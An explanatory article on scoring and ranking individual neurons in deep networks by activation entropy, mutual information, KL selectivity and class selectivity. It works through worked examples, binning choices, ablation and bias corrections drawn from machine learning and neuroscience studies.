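# Ranking single neurons in deep networks by entropy, selectivity and classification accuracy

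## What it means for a neuron to carry task information

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through successive layers of simple computing elements called neurons. A network may have hundreds of neurons or many millions, and researchers who want to know how it works often start by ranking them. They score each neuron by how much its output varies, how much information it carries about the task, or how much worse the network performs without it, then study the highest- and lowest-ranked neurons. Most of these scores come from information theory and neuroscience. They often produce different rankings, and much of the research concerns which of them, if any, identifies the neurons that matter.

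### Layers, neurons and activations

A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. For neuron j,

tⱼ = σ(bⱼ + Σₚ wₚⱼ tₚ)

where tₚ is the output of neuron p in the previous layer, wₚⱼ is the weight on the connection from p to j, bⱼ is the bias and σ is the fixed function. The result, tⱼ, is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights and biases. After training they stay the same, and only the activations change from one input to the next. The most common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive sum through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A sum of 2.3 gives an activation of 2.3, and a sum of −1.7 gives 0. A ReLU neuron can therefore be silent for most inputs. If it is silent for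 every input in the test, it is a dead neuron.

Much of the work on ranking neurons uses classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained one on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and ten outputs, one per digit, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each in between. The neurons to rank are the 200 in the hidden layers, which, unlike the outputs, have no known meaning.

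Convolutional networks, the standard design for larger images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, counted each feature map as a single unit and averaged over its grid when they measured selectivity. This gives one activation per image, as for an ordinary neuron.

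A neuron's score also depends on the inputs used to compute it. A network can memorise its training examples, so a neuron may look informative on them but be useless on new ones. Amjad and colleagues kept a fifth of the 60,000 MNIST training images out of training and computed the neurons' scores on those. They then removed neurons and measured how well the network classified a separate set of 10,000 test images.

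### Variation, information and use

A ranking can assess whether a neuron's activation varies between inputs, whether it depends on the label (the correct class), or whether the network uses that activation.

Activation entropy measures, in bits, how evenly a neuron's activations spread over a set of bins. A neuron that gives the same number for every input cannot help to tell inputs apart. But as Amjad and colleagues point out, a neuron that varies may follow a feature that has nothing to do with the class. In a digit classifier, that feature might be the thickness of the pen stroke. Mutual information measures how many bits of information the activation provides about the label on average. It can never exceed the entropy, so a neuron that hardly varies provides little information on average. Such a neuron can still be useful, however. In a task with a thousand classes, a neuron that is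 active for exactly one class is inactive nearly all the time, yet it separates that class perfectly.

Both of these scores can be computed from activations and labels alone, but whether the network uses a neuron also depends on what the later layers do with its activation. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with two identical neurons. To put numbers on their example, suppose that neurons A and B in the last hidden layer both output 1 for every image of a seven and 0 for every other image, and that the network's score for "seven" is 4A + 4B. On an image of a seven, "seven" scores 8 and the best-scoring wrong digit scores 3. On any other image, the right digit scores 3 and "seven" scores 0. Neuron A's output varies and identifies sevens without error, yet fixing it at zero changes no image's class, because "seven" still scores 4 on images of sevens. If B is fixed at zero as well, that score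 drops to 0 and the network gets every seven wrong.

So A passes the tests of variation and information but fails the test of use, at least while B is there, because the two are redundant. The network's arithmetic does involve A, but removing A shows that the network can do without it. Most experiments can measure "use" in this sense of whether the network needs the neuron.

A neuron can also be necessary for classification even though it carries no information about the class on its own. In another of Amjad and colleagues' examples, two neurons are each either on or off, and the correct class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class label, but together the two determine the class completely. If one of them is fixed at zero, the network is right only half the time. Information that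 neurons carry only jointly is called synergy, and no score computed from one neuron at a time can detect it.

Ablation is the usual test of whether a network uses a neuron. The experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at a constant for every input, without retraining the network or changing its weights, and measures how much worse the network performs. The constant is normally zero or the neuron's mean activation, and the choice matters because a value far outside the neuron's normal range could disrupt the later layers by itself. Morcos and colleagues found zero less damaging than the mean in their convolutional networks, while Amjad and colleagues found the mean slightly less damaging in a few of theirs. Cumulative ablation removes more and more neurons in a chosen order, so it can expose pairs like A and B that single removals miss. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable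 interpretability research*, note that ablation silences a neuron in a network that learned with that neuron in place. Neither single nor cumulative ablation can therefore show whether a network could have learned the task equally well without such neurons, and testing that requires changing the training.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

A neuron's score is easiest to interpret when the neuron represents one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them across shared neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory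 of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons, where red has the activations (1, 0), green (−½, √3/2) and blue (−½, −√3/2). These point in directions 120 degrees apart, so the colours remain distinct, but neither neuron represents a single colour. The first has a non-zero activation for all three, and the second for both green and blue. Superposition is probably not the only cause, since the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that polysemantic neurons also occur in models with spare capacity. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone. Whatever the cause, a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge of their own index, but it may still get a respectable score for mutual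 information.

If the meaningful features are mixtures of neurons, it is unclear why one should score single neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds to this doubt by recounting a 2021 experiment in which the inputs that most strongly activated random mixtures of neurons shared a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activated single neurons. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, offer a partial defence of studying single neurons. In a purely linear network, one could rotate a layer's activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the computation, so single neurons would have no special status. ReLU removes this freedom because activations can no longer go below zero. If high activity is also penalised, two neurons representing two independent variables incur the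 smallest penalty when each represents one variable. This holds only under certain conditions, including that most combinations of the two variables actually occur. The argument gives reason to expect that some neurons have a clear meaning, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular neuron does.

### From recorded cells to artificial networks

The habit of describing a neuron by what it responds to comes from neuroscience. In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, but the cells didn't respond to the spots of light and dark they showed the animals. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had spent several hours on one cell when they slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope and the cell suddenly went off, in Hubel's words, "like a machine gun". Many cells in this part of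 the brain turned out to respond to bars or edges at a particular orientation. Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959) made such cells famous.

Physiologists then needed to measure how sharply a cell distinguished one orientation from another. A common index takes the cell's firing rate at its preferred orientation, subtracts its rate at the perpendicular orientation, and divides by the sum of the two rates. A cell that fires 30 times a second at its preferred orientation and 10 times at the perpendicular one scores 0.5. Morcos and colleagues modelled their class selectivity index on measures like this, with classes in place of orientations.

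Noise can make an unselective neuron score high on the index, a weakness that predates its use on deep networks. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, simulated a cell with no orientation preference, added noise, and averaged ten trials per direction. A close variant of the index came out at 0.58, although the true value was zero. This happens because the experimenter labels whichever direction happened to give the largest response "preferred", then measures how far that same response exceeds the others. A researcher who picks a neuron's preferred class from the same data used to score it runs the same risk, though averages over hundreds of images per class contain far less noise than averages over ten trials.

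Neuroscientists also have to distinguish between a neuron carrying information and the brain using it. In *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) recorded from 216 neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain, while monkeys judged which way a cloud of flickering dots was drifting. Most of the neurons discriminated the direction about as well as the monkey did. This is strong evidence that the neurons carried information about direction, but Britten and colleagues had to cite separate, earlier experiments as evidence that the monkeys' judgements drew on MT. They also could not tell how many neurons the judgement required, because their results were consistent with either a small number of independent neurons or a much larger pool with overlapping signals.

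The search for selective neurons in artificial networks began with similar methods. Researchers looked for the inputs that activated a neuron most, or synthesised an image that maximised its activation. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) write that in image classifiers these methods typically produce edges for the early layers, textures for the middle layers and object-like images for the final layers. Other researchers reported neurons selective for cat faces or human bodies. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, in a network trained only to predict text. Two years later, as Leavitt and Morcos recount, Donnelly and Roegiest ablated this neuron and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

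Testing a neuron's role by silencing it is difficult in a brain, but in an artificial network it takes a line of code, and every activation can be inspected. Leavitt and Morcos therefore ask researchers to do more than show that selective neurons exist. They want falsifiable predictions, for example that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that ablating the more selective neurons will lower it more.

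### Why researchers rank neurons

Some researchers study single neurons to explain how a network works. Whittington and Dorrell describe a small example where this works well. The task is to separate four points into two classes that no straight line can divide in two dimensions. A third coordinate moves the classes apart by some distance. When the distance is large, the trained network represents the points with two neurons that follow the third coordinate. When it is small, the network uses four neurons, one for each point. Both methods solve the task, so you can easily tell which one a network has learned by looking at its individual neurons, but not from its accuracy alone.

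Others want to prune a network, shrinking it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. For this purpose, all that matters about a neuron is whether the network uses it. Neuron A in the example of the sevens is an ideal candidate for removal, but a ranking by mutual information with the label would keep both A and B because they score equally high. Barrett and colleagues cite ablation studies that removed more than 85% of a network's parameters with minimal loss of performance.

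Researchers can also use a ranking to change what a network does. Leavitt and Morcos single out work by David Bau and colleagues, who studied networks that generate images and identified sets of neurons that control whether windows or people appear. This is a much stronger result than showing only that those neurons are active whenever a window appears.

Studies that rank neurons follow much the same steps, whatever their purpose. Researchers record every neuron's activation on held-out inputs and use it to compute a score for each neuron. They then examine which inputs and classes activate the highest- and lowest-ranked neurons. Finally, they test the ranking by removing neurons, or by retraining the network with a penalty or reward for selectivity, and checking whether the ranking predicted the outcome.

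## Recording activations and computing a neuron's entropy

Activation entropy is the simplest of these scores to compute because it needs no labels. Researchers run a set of inputs through the trained network, record each neuron's activation for each input, sort the activations into bins, and use the bin counts to calculate how evenly the activations are spread. A bad choice at any step can make a neuron that varies look constant or a dead neuron look active.

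### From activations to bits

The first step is to choose the inputs. Held-out inputs guard against memorised examples. *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) computed entropy over all 10,000 images of each test set. Studies that aim to shrink a network often use its training data instead. *An Entropy-based Pruning Method for CNN Compression* (Luo and Wu, 2017) allows either the whole training set or part of it. To speed up a speech recogniser, *Reshaping Deep Neural Network for Fast Decoding by Node-Pruning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2014) counted activations over every frame of the training audio. The mix of inputs also affects the score. A neuron that is on for sevens and off for other digits has zero entropy over a set of only sevens, but high entropy if half the images are sevens. The set should therefore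 contain the classes in roughly the proportions expected in use.

In a convolutional network, the next step is to average each feature map over its positions. Luo and Wu do this for every image, producing a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. Averaging loses some information, since a strong response in one corner and a faint response everywhere can have the same mean. It also makes zero a poor threshold. Suppose each image activates only 10 of the 196 positions in a 14 × 14 map. After a ReLU no position can be negative, so the average is above zero for every image. Sorting the averages into zero and non-zero would then show no variation, even if the average is ten times higher for some images than for others.

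The experimenter now divides the range of activations into m bins. If nᵢ of the N inputs fall into bin i, the estimated probability of that bin is pᵢ = nᵢ/N, and the neuron's activation entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where empty bins add nothing. Entropy is 0 when every input falls into the same bin, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ m, when the inputs spread equally over all the bins. That maximum is 1 bit for two bins and 5.64 bits for fifty, so scores from different numbers of bins are not comparable. Some researchers use the natural logarithm instead, which divides every score by 1.44 and leaves the ranking alone. The minus sign is more important. The formula that He and colleagues printed lacks it, and anyone who copied it literally would get scores between −1 and 0, with the most variable neurons ranked last.

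### Five example neurons

Five hypothetical neurons show how the formula behaves on 1,000 inputs, 100 from each of ten classes. Their letters are unrelated to the two neurons for sevens in the previous section. Neuron A outputs 1 for class 1 and 0 for all other classes. B outputs 1 for classes 1 to 5 and 0 for the rest. C outputs 1 for half the inputs of every class and 0 for the rest. D is dead, so it always outputs 0. E outputs 2 for class 1 and 1 for all other classes.

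With two bins, one for zero and one for positive activations, A is on for 100 inputs and off for 900. Its entropy is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits. B and C are each on for 500 inputs and have an entropy of 1 bit. D and E each stay in one bin for all inputs, so their entropy is 0.

| Neuron | Entropy, threshold at 0 | Entropy, threshold at 1.5 | Entropy, three bins | Variance | Share of zeros |
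|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 90% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| E | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0% |

E's score of zero is misleading. E separates class 1 from the other classes exactly as well as A does, but scores zero because both of its values lie above the threshold. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives E an entropy of 0.47 bits, but gives A, B and C zero because all their values lie below it. No single threshold works for all five neurons, but three bins with edges at 0.5 and 1.5 do.

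B and C both have an entropy of 1 bit, even though B narrows the label down to five classes and C provides no information about it. Better bins cannot separate them, because entropy does not depend on the labels. Mutual information, which the next section covers, does separate them.

### How many bins, and where to put them

Amjad and colleagues found that sorting activations into two bins worked about as well as using more. They set the threshold at 0 for ReLU neurons and at 0.5 for sigmoid neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, and then repeated the analysis with finer bins. When they ablated neurons in order of score, starting with the lowest, accuracy followed nearly the same curve whatever the number of bins, so they concluded that finer bins hardly change the ranking. The evidence is somewhat indirect, since different rankings can produce similar curves, and it comes from fairly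 small networks without convolutions.

They also report an exception in sigmoid networks trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. In these networks, KL selectivity (one of the class-based scores in the next section) rises from the first hidden layer to the second. This rise appeared with four or eight bins but not with two. The rankings within each layer were still stable enough to leave the ablation curves almost unchanged. Two bins may therefore be enough for ranking neurons within a layer but too coarse for comparing layers.

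For ReLU neurons, a threshold at zero also has the advantage of not depending on scale. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. The neuron is on for the same inputs, but its activations are ten times larger and spread over more bins of any fixed width. *Information flows of diverse autoencoders* (2021) describes an experiment in which Saxe and colleagues fed random numbers through a single weight into one ReLU neuron, binned its activation and estimated how much information it carried about the input. The estimate kept rising as they increased the weight. For a neuron whose output depends only on the input, this information equals its activation entropy, so with fixed-width bins a neuron can rank higher merely because its weights are large.

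One remedy is to rescale each neuron's activations to a common range before binning them. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) does this with equal-sized bins. If the rescaling uses each neuron's own minimum and maximum, it creates two new problems. First, a neuron that outputs 1.001 for class 1 and 1.000 otherwise gets the same 0.47 bits as E, although the difference may be too small to affect anything downstream. Second, a single extreme activation can push all the others into one bin. If 999 activations lie between 0 and 1 and one is 100, fifty equal bins are each 2 wide, so the first bin contains all 999.

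Another remedy is to choose the bin edges from the data. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) places them so that each bin contains the same number of the distinct activation levels observed in a layer, which puts more edges where activations are dense. The neurons in a layer must share these edges for the ranking to work. If each neuron had its own equally filled bins, every neuron with continuously varying activations would have an entropy of log₂ m, so entropy could not distinguish them.

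Using many bins everywhere also causes problems. If each distinct value has its own bin, every neuron that never repeats a value over 1,000 inputs gets the same entropy, log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Finer bins also need more data, because a small sample leaves rare bins empty and makes the estimate too low. The Miller–Madow correction, one of four that *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares, adds (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where k is the number of occupied bins and N is the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, this adds 0.0007 bits with two bins and 0.07 bits with a hundred, which is rarely enough to change a ranking of single neurons.

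Estimates for whole layers are much less reliable. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that the estimates for a ReLU network failed completely with 30 bins. They implied that a later layer could contain more information about the label than the earlier layer feeding it, which is impossible.

### Before or after the ReLU

With two bins and a threshold at zero, a neuron's entropy is the same whether you compute it from the sum before the ReLU or the activation after it, because one is positive exactly when the other is. With more bins, the choice can matter a great deal. Truong and Hasson computed entropy before the ReLU, to reflect a neuron's sensitivity to its inputs regardless of sign, and the share of zeros after it. But later layers receive only the ReLU's output. If neuron D's sum ranges from −5 to −1, its entropy before the ReLU can be high even though it outputs zero for every input.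 Entropy before the ReLU therefore describes what a neuron responds to, but entropy after it is the better guide to what the rest of the network receives.

### Variance, zeros and on/off states

The same recordings yield several other scores of how much a neuron varies. The most familiar is variance, which needs no bins. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, justify using it on the grounds that a neuron's variance equals the expected squared error from replacing its activation with its mean. Replacing the lowest-variance neurons with their means therefore distorts the layer's activations least. The effect on the next layer also depends on the neurons' outgoing weights, which variance does not reflect.

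Variance and entropy often rank neurons differently. Multiplying A's activations by ten raises its variance from 0.09 to 9 but, with the threshold at zero, leaves its entropy at 0.47 bits. Rare, large activations also raise variance far more than entropy. A neuron that outputs 10 for one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.1, slightly more than A's, but an entropy of only 0.01 bits.

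An even simpler measure is the share of a neuron's activations that are zero. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, counted zeros at every position of each feature map in the image classifier VGG-16, over 50,000 images. They found 631 neurons that were zero more than 90% of the time. Luo and Wu object that this count treats an activation of 0.0001 as fully active and cannot identify a neuron that always outputs nearly the same positive number. Entropy with several bins avoids both problems, but entropy with a threshold at zero still counts 0.0001 as active, so it avoids only the second.

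A ReLU neuron's share of zeros fully determines its entropy when the threshold is zero, but the two measures produce different rankings. Neuron A is zero for 90% of inputs and has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A neuron that was zero only for class 1, which makes up 10% of inputs, would also have an entropy of 0.47 bits. Ranking by share of zeros would put A among the first neurons to be removed and the other neuron among the last.

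Quétu, Liao and Tartaglione (2024), in *The Simpler The Better*, use this two-bin entropy for a different purpose, to test whether a neuron uses its ReLU at all. They call a neuron on when its sum is positive and off when it is negative, and compute the entropy of these two states. The entropy is zero if the neuron is always off, and so contributes nothing, or always on, and so passes its sum through unchanged. In the second case, the next layer could in principle absorb the neuron. They average the entropy over each layer to find layers whose ReLUs could be removed. For this purpose E's score of zero is correct, because E's activation varies but its ReLU never alters it.

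Their method leaves sums of exactly zero out of the count, so it has to be applied to the sums before the ReLU. After a ReLU, every off state is an exact zero, and leaving those out would leave only on states and give every neuron an entropy of zero. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related definition, calling a neuron "almost stable" if it is in the same state for, say, at least 99% of samples. That corresponds to an on/off entropy of at most 0.08 bits.

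### Other quantities called entropy

Papers on neural networks use "entropy" for several quantities, and a low value can mean opposite things depending on the quantity. The most reliable way to identify the quantity is to check which set the probabilities in the formula sum to 1 over. For activation entropy, that set is the bins of one neuron's activation values, and each probability is the fraction of inputs whose activation falls in that bin.

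Category entropy is computed over classes, languages or some other set of categories. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes the probability that a neuron fires for each culture, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and computes their entropy. Applied to the ten classes here, this method gives A a score of 0 because it fires for only one class. B scores log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and C scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A neuron with low category entropy is therefore selective, whereas one with low activation entropy has an activation that hardly varies. D has no category entropy because it never fires, and the culture study excludes such inactive neurons before ranking.

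The entropy of a whole layer can mean at least four things. One is the entropy of the layer's joint on/off pattern, which is 2.36 bits for the five example neurons. Another is the sum of the neurons' separate entropies, which is slightly higher, at 2.47 bits, because B is always on when A is. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* computes this sum but calls it "activation pattern entropy", which suggests the joint pattern. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) pools a layer's activation values into one histogram with 50 bins, regardless of which neuron produced them. Pooling the example neurons into three bins gives 1.10 bits. *Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis* (2019) averages each neuron's output over the images of one class, then turns the averages into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides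 by the total. These probabilities sum to 1 across the neurons, and their entropy for class 1 in the example is 1.99 bits.

The joint pattern's entropy is also much harder to estimate than a single neuron's. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns and could have up to 100 bits of entropy, but 1,000 inputs can produce at most 1,000 patterns, so the estimate cannot exceed about 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, simulated 1,000 samples from up to 20 neurons that switched on and off independently. The estimate began to fall short of the true entropy at seven or eight neurons and levelled off near the 10-bit limit. They estimate that 10,000 inputs are enough for about ten neurons. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* suggests dividing the number of distinct patterns by the number of inputs as a check.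 When the result is close to 1, almost every input has its own pattern, and the standard corrections do not make the estimate reliable.

Output entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It uses the probabilities of the possible answers to a single input, so it requires no counting over a dataset. *LLM Microscope* (2025), for example, computes it over a language model's whole vocabulary at each position in a text.

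| Quantity | Probabilities add up over | Value in the example | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation entropy | bins of one neuron | A 0.47, C 1 | the neuron hardly varies |
| Category entropy | classes, languages or cultures | A 0, C 3.32 | the neuron is selective |
| Entropy of a layer's pattern | joint on/off patterns | 2.36 | the layer has few common patterns |
| Pooled entropy of a layer | bins shared by all neurons | 1.10 | most activations are similar |
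| Softmax entropy of a layer | neurons, for one class | 1.99 | a few neurons dominate |
| Output entropy | possible answers to one input | none | the network is confident |

Two other uses of "entropy" fit none of these rows. The "mapping entropy" in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) is a criterion for choosing which subset of neurons to keep, so it does not score neurons individually. The "entropy neurons" of language models are named for their effect on the output. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selects them by how their outgoing weights relate to the model's output layer, not by their own activation entropy.

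## Measuring how a neuron's response depends on the class

Activation entropy gives neurons B and C from the previous section the same score, although only B's activation depends on the class. Researchers mainly use three scores that compare a neuron's activations between classes: the class selectivity index, mutual information with the label, and Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity. All three are zero for C, but only some rank A, which is on for a single class, above B, which is on for five.

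### Three formulas

For the class selectivity index, Morcos and colleagues average a neuron's activation over the test images of each class. If μₘₐₓ is the highest of these class means and μᵣₑₛₜ is the neuron's mean activation over all the other classes, then

index = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

If activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0, when every class has the same mean activation, to 1, when only one class activates the neuron. A dead neuron would give 0/0, so *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds 10⁻⁷ to the denominator, which gives dead neurons an index of 0. Computing the index doesn't require binning the activations, and multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged.

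Mutual information does need bins. If T is the binned activation and Y is the label,

I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y)

H(T) is the activation entropy, and H(T|Y) is the average entropy within a class, weighted by class size. B and C both have an activation entropy of 1 bit. B is either always on or always off within each class, so its H(T|Y) is 0 and its mutual information is 1 bit. C is on for half the inputs in each class, so its H(T|Y) is 1 bit and its mutual information is 0.

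KL selectivity looks at one class at a time. For class y, it compares the neuron's activations within the class with its activations overall:

D(y) = Σₜ P(t|y) log₂ [P(t|y) / P(t)]

The score is the largest D(y) over all classes. Amjad and colleagues proposed it to find neurons that respond to one class out of many, which mutual information ranks low. Neuron A is on for every input in class 1 but for only a tenth of inputs overall, so D(1) = log₂ (1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. For each of the other nine classes, A is always off, as it is for 90% of all inputs, so D(y) = log₂ (1/0.9) = 0.15 bits.

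The average of D(y) over the classes, weighted by how common each class is, is the mutual information. For A, this is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits. KL selectivity is the largest D(y), so it is never smaller than the mutual information. For B, D(y) is 1 bit for all ten classes, so both measures equal 1 bit. This contradicts the claim by Amjad and colleagues that the two are equal only when both are zero.

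### The five neurons scored

With two bins and a threshold at zero, the example neurons score as follows.

| Neuron | Activation entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: on for class 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 1 |
| B: on for classes 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| C: on for half of every class | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: 2 for class 1, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

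Entropy ranks B and C joint first. Mutual information ranks B first and A second, because B halves the number of possible classes for every input, whereas A is off for 90% of inputs and then rules out only one class in ten. KL selectivity and the index reverse this order, since both are higher for a neuron that singles out one class. They differ on E only because of the threshold. With three bins, E has the same 0.47 bits of mutual information and 3.32 bits of KL selectivity as A. The index needs no threshold, but it is lower for E because E always outputs at least 1. If E's outputs were 10 and 9 instead of 2 and 1, its index would fall to 0.05, even though the next layer could cancel the added constant by adjusting its biases.

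The gap between A and B grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a perfect detector of one class has a mutual information of 0.011 bits and a KL selectivity of 9.97 bits. A neuron that is on for half the classes still scores 1 bit on both. The highest possible D(y) is log₂ (1/P(y)), so KL selectivity also favours detectors of rare classes when classes differ in size.

The scores can move in opposite directions in trained networks too. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation, a technique that standardises each neuron's inputs during training. Batch normalisation substantially lowered the selectivity index of the feature maps but raised their mutual information. They concluded that batch normalisation discourages maps that concentrate on one class and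 encourages maps with information about several. A researcher who computed only one score could have concluded that batch normalisation makes neurons less related to the class (from the selectivity index) or more related to it (from mutual information).

KL selectivity also has a weakness, because it depends entirely on each neuron's best class. Amjad and colleagues describe a layer in which one class is so easy to recognise that it gives the largest D(y) for every neuron. The ranking then reflects only how well each neuron recognises that class, and keeping only the top neurons could leave a network that cannot distinguish the other classes.

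Amjad and colleagues also define labelled mutual information, the number of bits a neuron provides about whether an input belongs to a particular class, again using the class that gives the highest value. A scores 0.47 bits and B 0.11, so this measure favours single-class detectors, as KL selectivity does. But it cannot exceed ordinary mutual information, so with 1,000 equally common classes a perfect detector scores 0.011 bits.

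### Too few images per class

The scores in the table assume exact frequencies, but a real sample contains chance differences between classes. Suppose C switched on at random for half of all inputs. It would be on for 53 of the 100 inputs in one class and 46 in another, and the mutual information formula would count these differences as information. They cannot cancel out, because mutual information is never negative. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average overestimate for large samples, which in bits is

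bias ≈ (bins − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where N is the number of inputs. For two bins, ten classes and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.0065 bits. For the 12,000 images on which Amjad and colleagues scored their MNIST networks, it is 0.0005 bits, which is too small to matter.

With 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, the bias gives a neuron that is on for a random half of the images an average score of about 0.014 bits, more than the 0.011 bits of a perfect one-class detector. The scores of such random neurons vary by only about 0.0006 bits around their average, so practically all of them would outrank the detector. Using ten bins would raise the bias to 0.13 bits.

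Subtracting the bias given by the formula works well for estimating the amount of information in Bâ's simulations. One simulation used a table of three age groups and four levels of insurance claim, with a true mutual information of 0.0097 nats (0.014 bits). With 100 samples, the uncorrected estimate was too high by about three times that amount, and the corrected one was centred near the true value. However, the correction doesn't change the ranking of neurons with the same number of bins, because it subtracts the same number from each neuron's estimate. The detector would end up at −0.003 bits, still below the random neurons at about zero.

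### Shuffling the labels

A better correction estimates the bias separately for each neuron. The researcher shuffles only the labels among the inputs and recomputes the mutual information. Shuffling destroys any real relationship between activation and class, so any information that remains is due to chance. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of brain cells, repeats this 100 times for each cell and subtracts the average shuffled score from the original.

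The random neuron averages 0.014 bits with either the real or the shuffled labels, so the correction brings it to about zero. The detector is on for only 50 of the 50,000 images. Shuffling scatters those images over nearly 50 classes, which gives about 0.004 bits. Subtracting this leaves 0.007 bits, so the detector now ranks well above the random neurons. The large-sample formula gives the wrong bias for the detector because it assumes that every combination of bin and class contains plenty of inputs, and the detector is on for far too few.

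The shuffled correction still takes too much from the detector, whose uncorrected score of 0.011 bits was already right. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, found the same problem in place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. A selective cell's real activity is confined to a few locations, but shuffling spreads it over many, which produces more bias than the real data contain. Their remedy is to subtract only a fraction of the shuffled score. They compute the real and shuffled scores on the full data and again on a smaller sample, then set

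fraction = (fall in the real score) / (fall in the shuffled score)

where each fall is the drop from the smaller sample to the full data. The detector's real score is about the same at both sizes, so the fraction is close to zero and its score stays at 0.011 bits. A random neuron's real score falls as fast as its shuffled one, so the fraction is about 1 and the correction removes everything.

| Expected score with 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, in bits | Random half-active neuron | Perfect one-class detector |
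|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Minus the bias formula | 0 | −0.003 |
| Minus the shuffled average | 0 | 0.007 |
| Minus a fraction of the shuffled average | about 0 | 0.011 |

Sheintuch and colleagues tested a closely related information score on simulated place cells. Subtracting the full shuffled average recovered 86% of the true value from 20 minutes of data, while the scaled version recovered 90% from less than six minutes. But the scaled version requires scoring every neuron at two sample sizes, and the simpler subtraction may be enough for a ranking. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports that the subtraction's error is slight when the true information is high, and that the correction matters most when the true information is low.

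Shuffles also provide a significance test. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation* counts a cell as informative if its real score exceeds all 100 shuffled ones. A neuron unrelated to the class would pass this test about once in 101 times, so about ten would pass in a layer of 1,000 such neurons. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) uses 10,000 shuffles per neuron and Holm's procedure to limit the chance of any false positive to 1%. Applying the same limit to 1,000 neurons would take about 100,000 shuffles per neuron, because the top neuron would need a p-value of 0.00001, and the smallest that 10,000 shuffles can give is about 0.0001.

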